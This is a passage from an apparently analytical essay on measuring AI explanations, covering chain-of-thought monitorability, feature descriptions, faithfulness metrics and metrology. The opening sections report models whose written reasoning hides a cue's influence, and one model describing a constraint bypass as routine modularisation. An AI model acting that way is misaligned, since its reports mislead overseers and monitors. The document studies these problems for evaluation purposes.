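In this and other kinds of test, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but it remained in a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, where the cue shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

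Astra's final answers to the same health questions acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did. This is better for patients, who read the answer, but it helps little if an auditor was relying on the reasoning. A single faithfulness score for the model would not show this difference.

Mayne and colleagues object that hint-based tests stop working as models improve. If a model ignores bad hints, testers have no hint-influenced answers to examine, yet the model may still explain its ordinary decisions badly. They quote the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged, "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." The results for Astra show that some cues still influence recent models. But a good score covers only the cues that testers thought of, and a bank's model could report all of those without mentioning that the postcode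 affected its decision.

### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a chain of thought on legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). A language model gives each score out of 4.

For the loan, "Debts are 62% of income, the limit is 50%, so refuse" would do well on both legibility and coverage. "Check the file, then refuse" is just as legible but has almost no coverage.

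The researchers checked the scoring model by gradually degrading a chain of thought that a person had judged perfect. They made the wording more flowery, then nonsensical, and finally replaced it with random characters. In other versions they removed progressively more steps, until only a stated intention to solve the problem remained. The scores fell as expected. This is a sensible first check, but it provides little evidence about borderline cases, and it compares the scores with what the model's designers expected rather than with how well other readers understood the text.

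Neither score measures faithfulness. A model can reach an answer one way and write out a clear, complete derivation that reaches it another way. Easily readable wording can also mislead. In one coding test, OpenAI found that Astra often described a workaround as normal code modularisation, while Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reader could easily miss what Astra had done.

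Another problem with coverage is that the steps a reader needs may not be steps the model took. A person who knows that 12 times 12 is 144 doesn't work it out, and a capable model can do the same with much harder problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found a large increase in the same ability in Astra. A low coverage score for such a model may mean that it omitted steps it had taken, or that it didn't need to write out the steps to solve the problem. If testers reward coverage anyway, the model may add derivations for the reader's benefit.

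OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. It draws on two indirect indicators, how well models do without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write, and calls both imperfect.

### Scoring descriptions of a model's internal activity

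If a model's written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can examine the model's internal state, a long list of numbers called activations that change with every word it processes. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these lists down into features, which are patterns that are active on some pieces of text and inactive on most. One feature might respond to mentions of unpaid bills. A model can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models both to describe what each feature responds to and to score those descriptions.

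The basic test resembles forward simulation. A reader, usually another language model, sees the description and some passages of text, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Suppose the description is "late loan payments", and the tester picks ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't. The reader identifies six of the first ten and correctly rejects nine of the other ten, for an average accuracy of 75%. The four passages it missed are about overdue library books and late rent. The description was too narrow, and "anything overdue" would probably score better.

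The score depends on which inactive passages are used. Passages about late payments are easy to tell from football reports, but harder to tell from passages about payments made on time. Even with a perfect score, an auditor would know only when the feature is active. The feature might have no effect on the decision to refuse a loan, so the auditor would also need to change the feature and record what happens to the answer.

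Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the whole internal state instead of single features. One language model turns the activations into a short text, and a second tries to recover the activations from that text alone. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activations scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. The systems in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8. A great advantage of this measure is that nobody needs to know the right description in advance.

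But a description that recovers the numbers well can still be false. The descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred from word to word were more reliable. The writing also got worse as the FVE rose, which made the descriptions harder to read.

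The descriptions still contain real information. In the odd-number case, they showed that Opus 4.6 had registered the reward for even numbers, which its written output never mentioned. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own. Opus 4.6 became much more likely to give an odd number, as the user had asked. Few explanation metrics include such a direct causal test. In a similar experiment, on the rhyme a model was planning for a poem, the change worked only about half the time.

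Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how neural networks work, but has moved towards research that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less, which he thinks makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. He also sees a growing need for interpretability in investigations of misbehaviour, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Because the text descriptions still contain false claims, they are better suited to helping an investigator decide where to look than to serving as a certified account of a decision.

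### Figures in system cards

A system card is a document in which a developer reports tests of a new model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors had asked developers, in a 2025 paper, to report when models reason less in visible text. The Astra card reports this and gives g-mean² scores for hint-based and other tests, broken down by the length of the reasoning and by what the monitor could see. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic has also used descriptions of internal activity in its pre-release checks, and included an example in the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

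These figures can't be used to compare the two companies. OpenAI's score measures how well a monitor detects something, while Anthropic's result is about how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning. Even if both companies published g-mean², their scores would be comparable only if they used the same questions, cues, monitor and rules for discarding noisy cases. OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the comparison, and a different monitor could give different scores.

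Comparisons within one card also need care. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test, but it also wrote much less, and at equal lengths the gap was often smaller. The comparison at medium effort is more relevant to someone who will use that setting, and the comparison at equal lengths is more relevant to someone who wants to know why the scores differ. In a test about asking for the user's consent, OpenAI attributed most of the missed cases to disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for instance over which file operation needed approval.

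The FVE isn't a reliable way to compare models either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured lower values for Opus 4.6 than for two smaller Claude models, yet the descriptions for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of how informative they were.

All these monitors are language models given a specific question to answer. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well one can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. A model could score very well on monitorability even if a loan officer couldn't understand its reasoning, so a high score doesn't show a buyer that staff or customers would understand it.

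Outside researchers are better placed to compare developers. Mayne and colleagues gave every model the same cases and the same five readers, which makes the comparison between models fair. On those cases, highly misleading explanations were 1.4 percentage points less common with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Gemini 3 Pro. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

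## Whether the metrics are repeatable and agree with one another

A laboratory that scores a bank's explanation tool should get the same result if it repeats the test, and so should another laboratory using its own software. Two metrics for faithfulness should also rank competing tools in roughly the same order. Metrics that need no human readers often fail to meet these requirements.

Test results are easiest to repeat on the same software. A deletion score that replaces each feature with its average involves no randomness, so it comes out the same every time. Metrics that use random colours or random groups of features vary from run to run, but averaging more runs reduces the variation. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeat exactly, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error.

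### Images as raters

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows methods that psychologists use to judge tests when they don't know the right answers. In psychology, several raters may give a person the same set of tests, and the scores are of little use if they depend on the rater. In the paper's analogy, the neural network is the person, the attribution methods are the tests, and each image is a rater. A reliable metric should therefore rank the attribution methods in much the same order on every image.

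Krippendorff's alpha expresses this agreement as a number:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the order is always the same, 0 means that it is random, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Suppose a deletion test ranks three explanation tools on three refused loan applications:

| Application | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
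|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For complete rankings like these, one can measure disagreement as the squared difference between two ranks. This averages 4/9, or about 0.44, for two ranks of the same tool, and 1.5 for any two of the nine ranks in the table. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5, or about 0.70. If the third application had reversed the order completely, alpha would be about −0.19, even though the other two still agreed.

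Tomsett's team note that researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) gives Krippendorff's own threshold as 0.67, which the invented example would narrowly meet.

Tomsett and colleagues used a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, 10,000 test images and four attribution methods. They added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without consulting the model. They calculated AOPC (the average drop in the model's score as pixels go) by removing up to 100 pixels, either the most or the least important first. They also tested a "faithfulness" score, the correlation between each pixel's importance and the drop when the tester replaces only that pixel. These are the alphas, with 100 removals for AOPC:

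| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Even the highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65. Including the edge detector raised it from 0.37, because AOPC ranked that detector low fairly consistently. A vendor could make a metric look more reliable in the same way, by adding an obviously bad tool to the comparison.

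The replacement colour also changed which method scored best. When the most important pixels were replaced first, the gradient × input method scored best with the average colour, and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector scored best. It treats plain areas as unimportant, and painting those in the average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

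Across images, AOPC scores with the two kinds of colour correlated at 0.58 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method. AOPC and the faithfulness score correlated at only 0.00 to 0.34, although both are supposed to measure the same property.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one task and present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong. The analogy with human raters is also imperfect, because raters assess the same person, while SHAP may be more faithful on some images than on others. A low alpha therefore doesn't prove that the metric is at fault. A low alpha is still a problem for an applicant, because a tool's good average score is weak evidence about the explanation in one letter.

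### Later comparisons

A large comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026), is more encouraging. It applied 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics to models that read documents such as forms and receipts, and found strong correlations among five faithfulness metrics, including AOPC and faithfulness correlation. Faithfulness correlation compares the total importance assigned to a group of features with the drop in the model's output when those features are removed.

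Part of the improvement may come from Saifullah and colleagues comparing rankings over whole datasets, which evens out the differences between individual inputs that Tomsett's team measured. Most of their 13 methods also did badly throughout, and metrics can agree more easily on which methods are weak than on the order of the best ones. A buyer could use such metrics to rule out poor methods with some confidence, but could rely much less on a small difference between two good ones.

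Infidelity and monotonicity had no correlation with the other faithfulness metrics. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also found that infidelity agreed little with other metrics. It proposes a metric that measures how well a predictor built from the explanations reproduces the model's outputs. The new metric had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the metric called faithfulness correlation and only 0.12 with infidelity.

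Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity and monotonicity unreliable. The stronger evidence for this is that these metrics often showed no statistically significant difference between attribution methods. A low correlation alone would not justify the claim, because infidelity also tests whether the attributions have the right size, so it could be a good measure of something different. Both 2026 studies used random noise to calculate infidelity, so other versions might do better.

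A different kind of test can be highly reliable. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class to be explained. If the model has identified a cat, the positive importance should fall on the cat pictures, and "precision" is the share that does. For one network, the alpha for precision was 0.88 on pictures of cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on a set covering 1,000 classes. For a smaller network, every alpha was below 0.6, so anyone reporting a metric's reliability has to name the model and data used.

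Fresz and colleagues also show that a reliable metric can give a high score to a useless explanation, such as one that gets perfect precision by assigning all importance to a single pixel in a cat picture. Different metrics usually ranked the attribution methods differently, even when each metric was consistent from image to image.

### Which metrics are redundant

If two metrics always gave the same ranking, a laboratory could save money by dropping one. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, looked for such pairs among 14 metrics, using nine attribution methods and three fake ones. They used Kendall's tau, which without ties is

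τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 0.9 means that two metrics rank 95% of the pairs of methods in the same order. Tau was 0.94 to 1.00 between sparseness and entropy, which both measure how concentrated the importance is, and 0.88 to 1.00 between maximum and average sensitivity. No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated on every model and dataset.

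Metrics that are redundant on one kind of data may not be redundant on another. *DocXEval* found only a moderate correlation between sparseness and entropy, roughly 0.54 to 0.66. A laboratory that dropped one of them because of a study on photographs might therefore lose information when testing a document model.

The fake explanations were a random map, an edge detector and a blob fixed at the centre of the image. None of them depends on what the model does, so a faithfulness metric should rank all three near the bottom. No faithfulness metric did so on every model and dataset. Pixel flipping, another name for the deletion test, ranked the random map highly on one of the networks.

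Changing the replacement colour had large effects here too. For pixel flipping, the tau between rankings with different colours was sometimes below 0.2. For selectivity, a related metric that removes whole patches instead of single pixels, it stayed above 0.85. Selectivity is therefore a better candidate for a standard on repeatability, but it also gave the random map a good rank. Stassin and colleagues recommend testing with several replacement values.

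### Testing the metrics themselves

Fake explanations are a simple form of meta-evaluation, which means evaluating the evaluation method. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed a fuller procedure called MetaQuantus. A good metric, in their view, should ignore trivial changes and react to destructive ones. The procedure has four steps:

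1. Explain a set of images with several attribution methods and score the explanations.
2. Add noise too faint to change the model's answer, either to the images or to the model's weights, then explain and score again.
3. Do the same with noise heavy enough to change the answer.
4. Compare the scores and rankings with the original ones, and average the results into a number from 0 to 1.

The ranking check after faint noise counts how often an attribution method keeps its place. After heavy noise, the check is how often the score gets worse. Some results for photographs were:

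| Metric | Same place after faint noise in the image | Worse score after heavy noise in the image | Overall, including noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Pointing game | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

This test ranked three attribution methods, so random rankings would put a method in the same place a third of the time. The 0.34 for faithfulness correlation is therefore about what chance would give. The pointing game, which checks whether the most important pixel falls inside a box around the object, is very consistent, but a large box can contain that pixel even when the explanation is worthless.

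The overall scores should be read with some caution. One of the four parts is an average p-value, which is normally about 0.5 when noise makes no real difference, so even an ideal metric would be unlikely to score close to 1. It is also debatable whether every score should get worse after destructive noise. Entropy measures only how concentrated an explanation is, and an explanation of a scrambled model can be just as concentrated and could be perfectly faithful to that model.

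Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric may still not be valid. Checking validity requires a known correct explanation, which a neural network doesn't provide. Maximum sensitivity does fairly well in their test. But it failed to detect explanations made of random noise in the earlier study of a huge decision tree, where the correct explanations were known.

Meta-evaluation is more useful for improving a metric than for approving one. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) used MetaQuantus to test a modification that compares each explanation with its inverse. The modification made all the metrics tested more reliable. Pixel flipping improved most, becoming better at distinguishing meaningful inputs and models from random ones.

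Researchers disagree about whether to use faithfulness metrics while they remain unreliable. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), written for health care, leaves them out because nobody has validated them. It includes the local Lipschitz estimate, a stability metric, as a reliable measure, although Stassin and colleagues found that the edge detector scored among the best methods on that metric. Hedström and colleagues advise against ignoring faithfulness, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) recommends using it alongside other criteria. Because a stable explanation can still be wrong, keeping faithfulness metrics seems better, as long as nobody treats their scores as pass marks.

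### Twelve properties, seven properties and 41 groups

Reviewers have tried to put the metrics in order. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected 606 papers from 2014 to 2020, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. One in three of those 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few convincing examples, and one in five tested the method with users. Nauta and colleagues divide explanation quality into twelve properties, the "Co-12":

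| Concerned with | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity |
| Presentation | Compactness, composition, confidence |
| The user | Context, coherence, controllability |

Correctness means faithfulness, continuity means stability, and compactness means size. Contrastivity measures how well an explanation distinguishes between possible outcomes, and coherence measures how well it fits what the user already believes. An explanation can do well on some of these and badly on others, so a single explainability score would hide those differences.

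Earlier reviews listed between 10 and 90 metrics. The more recent VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups with similar procedures, and uses seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The groups make it much easier to find alternative metrics, but metrics with similar procedures can still give different results, as deletion tests do when they replace the deleted pixels with different colours.

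The two reviews also use different words for similar ideas, such as "compactness" and "parsimony". The names of individual metrics are just as inconsistent. Stassin and colleagues tested two metrics called monotonicity. One adds features in order of importance and checks whether the model's score keeps rising, and the other uses the uncertainty of the model's estimate. The first originally gave only a yes or no, and the answer was almost always no, so they changed it to a percentage, which created a third version. By contrast, pixel flipping and deletion are two names for one procedure.

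A laboratory can't assume that two reports with the same metric name describe the same test. Shared toolkits help, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* describes Quantus, which has more than 30 metrics, as one of the most comprehensive. But users of the same toolkit still choose their own settings.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

Gipiškis and Kurasova examined eleven surveys and found five recurring problems. Developers of metrics often fail to name the property they want to measure, to specify where the results hold, to test sensitivity and stability, to discuss conflicts with other metrics, or to release code. Their remedy is the XAI Evaluation Card, a form with twelve fields that the developers of a metric would publish with it. They filled one in for the deletion score:

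| Field | What developers enter | Entry for the deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Metric name | A unique name | Deletion area under the curve |
| Target property | The quality to measure, with a definition | Faithfulness |
| Grounding level | Computation only, simple user studies or real use | Computation only |
| Evaluation context | Types of model, data and explanation | Attributions for single outputs, on images and text |
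| Assumptions | What must be true for the score to make sense | Removing important features lowers the model's score, and the replacement value is meaningful |
| Implementation | Whether code is available, and where | Yes, with a link |
| Validation evidence | Sensitivity, stability, links with other metrics, cost | Highly sensitive to the replacement value, moderate to high cost |
| Gaming risk | How to score well without a better explanation | Select features that make the input look unnatural once masked |
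| Known failure cases | When the score misleads | Highly correlated features |
| Relationship to other metrics | Similar metrics and known conflicts | Similar to comprehensiveness, a test for text; may conflict with faithfulness correlation |
| Disagreement handling | Which property takes priority, and why | Prefer deletion to insertion if the user must know which features are necessary |
| Limitations | Where not to use the metric | Not alone, unless a tester corrects for unnatural inputs |

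The gaming and disagreement fields are the most valuable, because metric papers seldom cover either. However, the example's gaming risk entry treats a high deletion score as good, when lower is better, and its entry on correlated features also has the direction backwards. Adding a field to the form for whether high or low is better would be an easy improvement.

A card describes a metric in general, so a laboratory would also have to report the settings of each test. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports its settings well. For example, it specifies that faithfulness correlation uses 50 random groups, each covering 30% of the features, and replaces feature values with the training average. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a separate card for the explanation method, containing a description of the method and its test scores. Sarpong and Commey want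 researchers to report several metrics together with any disagreements between them, which would make it harder for a vendor to publish only the flattering result.

Such rules could fix much of the confusion over names, missing code and hidden settings. But they would not make an unstable metric stable, and a developer could fill in all twelve fields honestly for a metric that measures the wrong thing. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card does not settle which properties explanations should have.

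A card also cannot settle conflicts like the one between deletion and insertion for every use. Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness metric down into three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. For example, a tester could check only that the score falls, or also that it falls by the predicted amount, and could then report an average or a correlation. More images or runs would reduce random error, but these tests would still check different claims about the model. Someone has to decide which claim the bank is making in its letter, and the card can only record that decision.

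## Whether comprehensibility can meet the requirements of physical measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long-established rules for deciding what a number refers to and how far to trust it. Most of these rules are in two documents from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) defines the terms, and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) explains how to calculate the uncertainty of a result. The third edition of the VIM (JCGM, 2012) assumes that measurement works on the same basic principles in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering. It does not list psychology, although whether a loan applicant understands a refusal is at least partly a psychological question.

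Mass is a simple example of what the rules require:

| Requirement | Meaning | For a one-kilogram steel weight |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | A full description of the quantity to measure | The mass of the weight itself, which differs slightly from a balance's reading because air supports the weight |
| Scale | What the numbers allow people to conclude | Zero means no mass, and 2 kg is twice 1 kg |
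| Reference | Something agreed that fixes the unit | The kilogram, which since 2019 has had a definition based on a constant of nature |
| Calibration | Comparing an instrument with known values | A balance shows 1,000.2 g for a standard of 1,000 g, so the user subtracts 0.2 g |
| Traceability | An unbroken chain of calibrations back to the reference | Shop scale, inspector's weights, laboratory's weights, national standard |
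| Uncertainty | A range of reasonable values | 1,000.00 g ± 0.05 g, with a stated probability |
| Comparison between laboratories | Evidence that others get the same result | National institutes weigh the same object in turn |

Some explanation metrics do not meet these requirements only because nobody has done the necessary work. That work is less certain to succeed for tests of human understanding.

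### Specifying what to measure

JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". One of its examples is measuring a steel rod in a room at 23 °C when the intended quantity is its length at 20 °C. Steel expands by roughly 12 micrometres per metre for each degree, so the reading for a one-metre rod is about 35 micrometres too long and must be corrected. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* points out that, under this definition, analysts must think clearly about what they intend to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

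For the bank's refusal letters, a full specification might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | One named version of the credit model, with refusals picked at random from last year |
| Explanation format | A one-page printed letter giving up to four reasons |
| Reader population | Adults in one country whose first loan application was refused in the past year |
| Task | Say whether the model would approve each of 20 altered versions of the application |
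| Training | None, and no feedback during the test |
| Time | 15 minutes, straight after reading, with the letter still in hand |

The measurand could then be the share of these readers who get at least 16 of the 20 answers right.

A "comprehensibility score of 0.8" reported alone specifies none of the six items. If each item had only three reasonable options, the score could refer to any of 729 (3⁶) different quantities. The choice of task alone can reverse a result. In the experiments with apartment prices, people who saw the small model's weights were best at predicting its output but worse at correcting its mistake.

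Even the full specification does not fully determine which readers are tested. "Adults whose first loan application was refused" includes accountants and people who struggle to read, and two laboratories could recruit quite different mixtures of them. JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that remains because a definition can contain only a finite amount of detail. It sets a lower limit on the uncertainty of any result. This limit is usually tiny for a steel weight, but for a population of readers it could easily be the largest part of the total uncertainty.

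Testing can also change what is being measured. A voltmeter draws a little current from a battery and so lowers the voltage it measures, but an engineer can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the two internal resistances. Similarly, 20 questions about a letter will make most people read it more carefully than they would at home. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with coloured curves, participants also practised on 20 curves with feedback before the test. Nobody has a formula for removing the effects of the practice or the questions. The measurand should therefore be defined as understanding under test conditions, with the caveat that applicants at home may understand less.

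Metrics that only need a computer can meet this requirement today. A deletion score is well specified once a laboratory fixes the model, the inputs, the replacement value and the number of steps. It then measures how the model's output drops under that procedure, which is not the same as faithfulness. Metrologists accept other quantities that are defined by a procedure. Rockwell hardness, for example, depends on how deep a particular tip sinks into a metal under a particular force, and a different tip gives a different scale. Engineers find it useful because metals that test as harder also tend to be stronger and to wear more slowly. Deletion scores have no comparable record of being linked to other useful properties, and in the study by Colin and colleagues, faithfulness scores poorly predicted which explanations helped people.

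### What kind of scale a score has

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four kinds, and his terms are still in use:

| Scale | What the numbers show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Only which category something is in | Blood groups numbered 1 to 4 |
| Ordinal | Order, but not distance | First, second and third place in a race |
| Interval | Order and distance, with an arbitrary zero | Temperature in degrees Celsius |
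| Ratio | Order, distance and a true zero | Mass |

Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. A day at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as one at 10 °C, because 0 °C does not mean an absence of heat. Metrology also includes weaker scales. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations* has separate entries for ordinal quantities and nominal properties, and the vocabulary's examples of an ordinal quantity include a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five.

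Satisfaction ratings are ordinal in the same way, so their averages are less reliable than they seem. Suppose two customers each give letter A a 3 out of 5, while one gives letter B a 2 and the other gives it a 5. B has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But "strongly agree" (5) may be only slightly stronger than "agree" (4). If the five answers were scored 1, 2, 3, 3.4 and 3.8 instead, their order would be the same, but B would average 2.9, which is lower than A's 3.

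Test scores have a similar problem, because the ratio between two readers' scores depends on the questions asked. A reader who gets 16 of 20 questions right scores 0.8, and one who gets 8 right scores 0.4. The first has twice as many right answers, and that ratio is meaningful because a count has a true zero. If the test adds ten questions so easy that both readers get them all right, the scores become 26/30, or 0.87, and 18/30, or 0.60. The ratio drops from 2 to about 1.4, although neither reader's understanding has changed. Allowing for guessing also changes the ratio. If each of the original 20 questions had five possible answers, guessing would give 0.2 on average, and the better reader would be three times as far above that level as the other (0.6 against 0.2).

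The same applies to the metrics that involve no people. AOPC, the average drop in the model's output as a tester removes inputs, has a meaningful zero, and an AOPC of 0.30 is twice as large a drop as 0.15, but the explanation isn't necessarily twice as faithful. Counts of rules have a ratio scale for size, but nobody has shown that a list of ten rules is twice as hard to follow as a list of five. So these metrics often have a good scale for what they calculate, but at best an ordinal one for the property of interest. An ordinal scale is enough to choose the better of two letters, but not to support a vendor's claim to have made decisions "20% more comprehensible".

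### Whether understanding is a quantity

People can show that masses add up by checking that two half-kilogram weights balance a one-kilogram weight. There is no obvious way to combine two people who each half understand a letter into one who fully understands it.

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), the psychologist Joel Michell argued that whether an attribute has a quantitative structure is an empirical question, and that psychologists have mostly assumed the answer. He partly blamed Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Under that definition, almost any consistent way of scoring counts as measurement, and nobody has to check whether the attribute comes in amounts.

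Michell asked for evidence and left open the possibility that someone could provide it. In the 1960s, mathematicians and psychologists developed conjoint measurement, a theory that describes how to check whether something behaves like a quantity without joining two objects together. A researcher looks at how two factors, such as a reader's ability and a question's difficulty, combine to affect the results. If the order of the results follows certain patterns, both factors behave like quantities.

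A well-known reply to Michell uses a model from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which has the same two factors:

P(right answer) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is how well the reader understands and δ is how hard the question is. If one reader has a θ of 1 and another has a θ of 0, their chances of answering a question with a δ of 0 correctly are 73% and 50%. On an easier question, with a δ of −1, their chances are 88% and 73%. The gap shrinks from 23 to 15 percentage points, but the gap in the logarithm of the odds is exactly 1 both times. The comparison between two readers therefore doesn't depend on which questions they got, which solves the problem with the ten easy questions. The result is an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero.

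The model can also be shown to be wrong, which is a strength. If a question about debt ratios were the hardest in the test for most borrowers and the easiest for accountants, no single value of δ would fit both groups, and the tester would have to drop the question or treat the groups separately. Supporters say a good fit is the evidence of quantitative structure that Michell wanted.

Michell was not persuaded, and pointed to what he called the Rasch paradox. If readers never made random slips, each would get every question below their level right and every question above it wrong. The results would put readers and questions in order but give no distances between them, because the Rasch model derives those distances from how erratic people's answers are. Removing the errors would therefore make the measurement less informative, which would be strange.

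*Measurement across the Sciences* (2021), by the metrologist Luca Mari and the measurement researchers Mark Wilson and Andrew Maul, avoids much of this dispute by dropping the idea that only quantities can be measured. In their account, a result must depend on the property in question and not on other things, and it must mean the same to everyone who uses it. An ordinal result, or even a yes or no, can then be a measurement if there is evidence that it meets both conditions. These conditions are still demanding. Satisfaction ratings would probably not meet them as a measurement of understanding, because in Baer and colleagues' worst group, where people were close to guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood the AI.

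This approach seems more promising for AI decisions, partly because the results of the 51 participants who received fully faithful explanations in the curve experiment look more like two groups than a range of levels of understanding. A person who guesses gets at least 16 of 20 answers right only about 0.6% of the time, so the participants who reached that score had probably learned something the others hadn't.

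If that is typical, a tester can measure comprehensibility by the share of readers who pass. This share has a true zero, and 40% is twice 20%. Michell's objection doesn't apply because the share describes a population, not how much any one person understands. Somebody still has to justify the threshold of 16, and a letter that many readers only partly understood would need a finer scale.

### References, calibration and traceability

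Calibrating an instrument requires something with a known value. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson et al., 2024) describes an example from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national metrology institute. A thermocouple is an electrical thermometer, and great heat makes its readings drift. NPL put a small metal ingot with a known melting point inside one. Whenever the metal melts, the device can compare its reading with that temperature and correct itself.

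Synthetic data with planted answers are explainable AI's closest equivalent to that ingot. A trained model may not use what the data contain, so a better reference specifies the model too. Baer and colleagues did this with an invented AI, and researchers also do it with a decision tree whose every step they can read. The tester then knows the correct explanation and can make it worse by known amounts.

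Suppose a faithfulness metric gives 0.90 to a correct explanation and 0.80, 0.52 and 0.51 to versions with 85%, 70% and 55% of the correct content. The metric works for the better versions but can hardly distinguish the two worst. Testing a metric on explanations of known quality is much like a calibration laboratory testing a scale with known weights. The maximum sensitivity metric has already failed an easier check of this kind, which used random noise in place of explanations.

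A calibration on curves or small pictures may not carry over to credit files. In laboratory medicine, a reference material is called commutable if it behaves in the analyser as patients' blood does. Without commutability, an analyser can measure the reference correctly and still give wrong results for patients. Nobody has shown that planted pictures are commutable with loan applications, and the reliability of these metrics has varied a lot between models and datasets, which is a reason to doubt it. Invented applicants and a published scoring table would be a more sensible reference for a bank, though the metric might still behave differently on a neural network.

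Germany's metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), runs TraCIM, a service that could help with a different part of the task. *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025) describes it as a selection of test data sets for validating the evaluation algorithms in metrological software. For example, a manufacturer's program might have to fit a cylinder to points from a machine part. The manufacturer runs the program on PTB's points, sends back the diameter, and learns whether it is close enough to the reference result. This works because the cylinder that best fits the points by an agreed criterion has one correct diameter.

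Many explanation metrics have one correct value in the same sense. An institute could publish the correct AOPC, deletion score and entropy for a frozen model, a thousand invented applications and fixed settings. It could do the same for Shapley values if it also fixed how to treat missing features. A laboratory that got 0.41 where the reference result was 0.354 would know that it had a bug or the wrong settings. The service would be cheap and would clear up much of the confusion over metrics with the same name. However, it would only check whether software calculates a metric correctly, not whether the metric is misleading.

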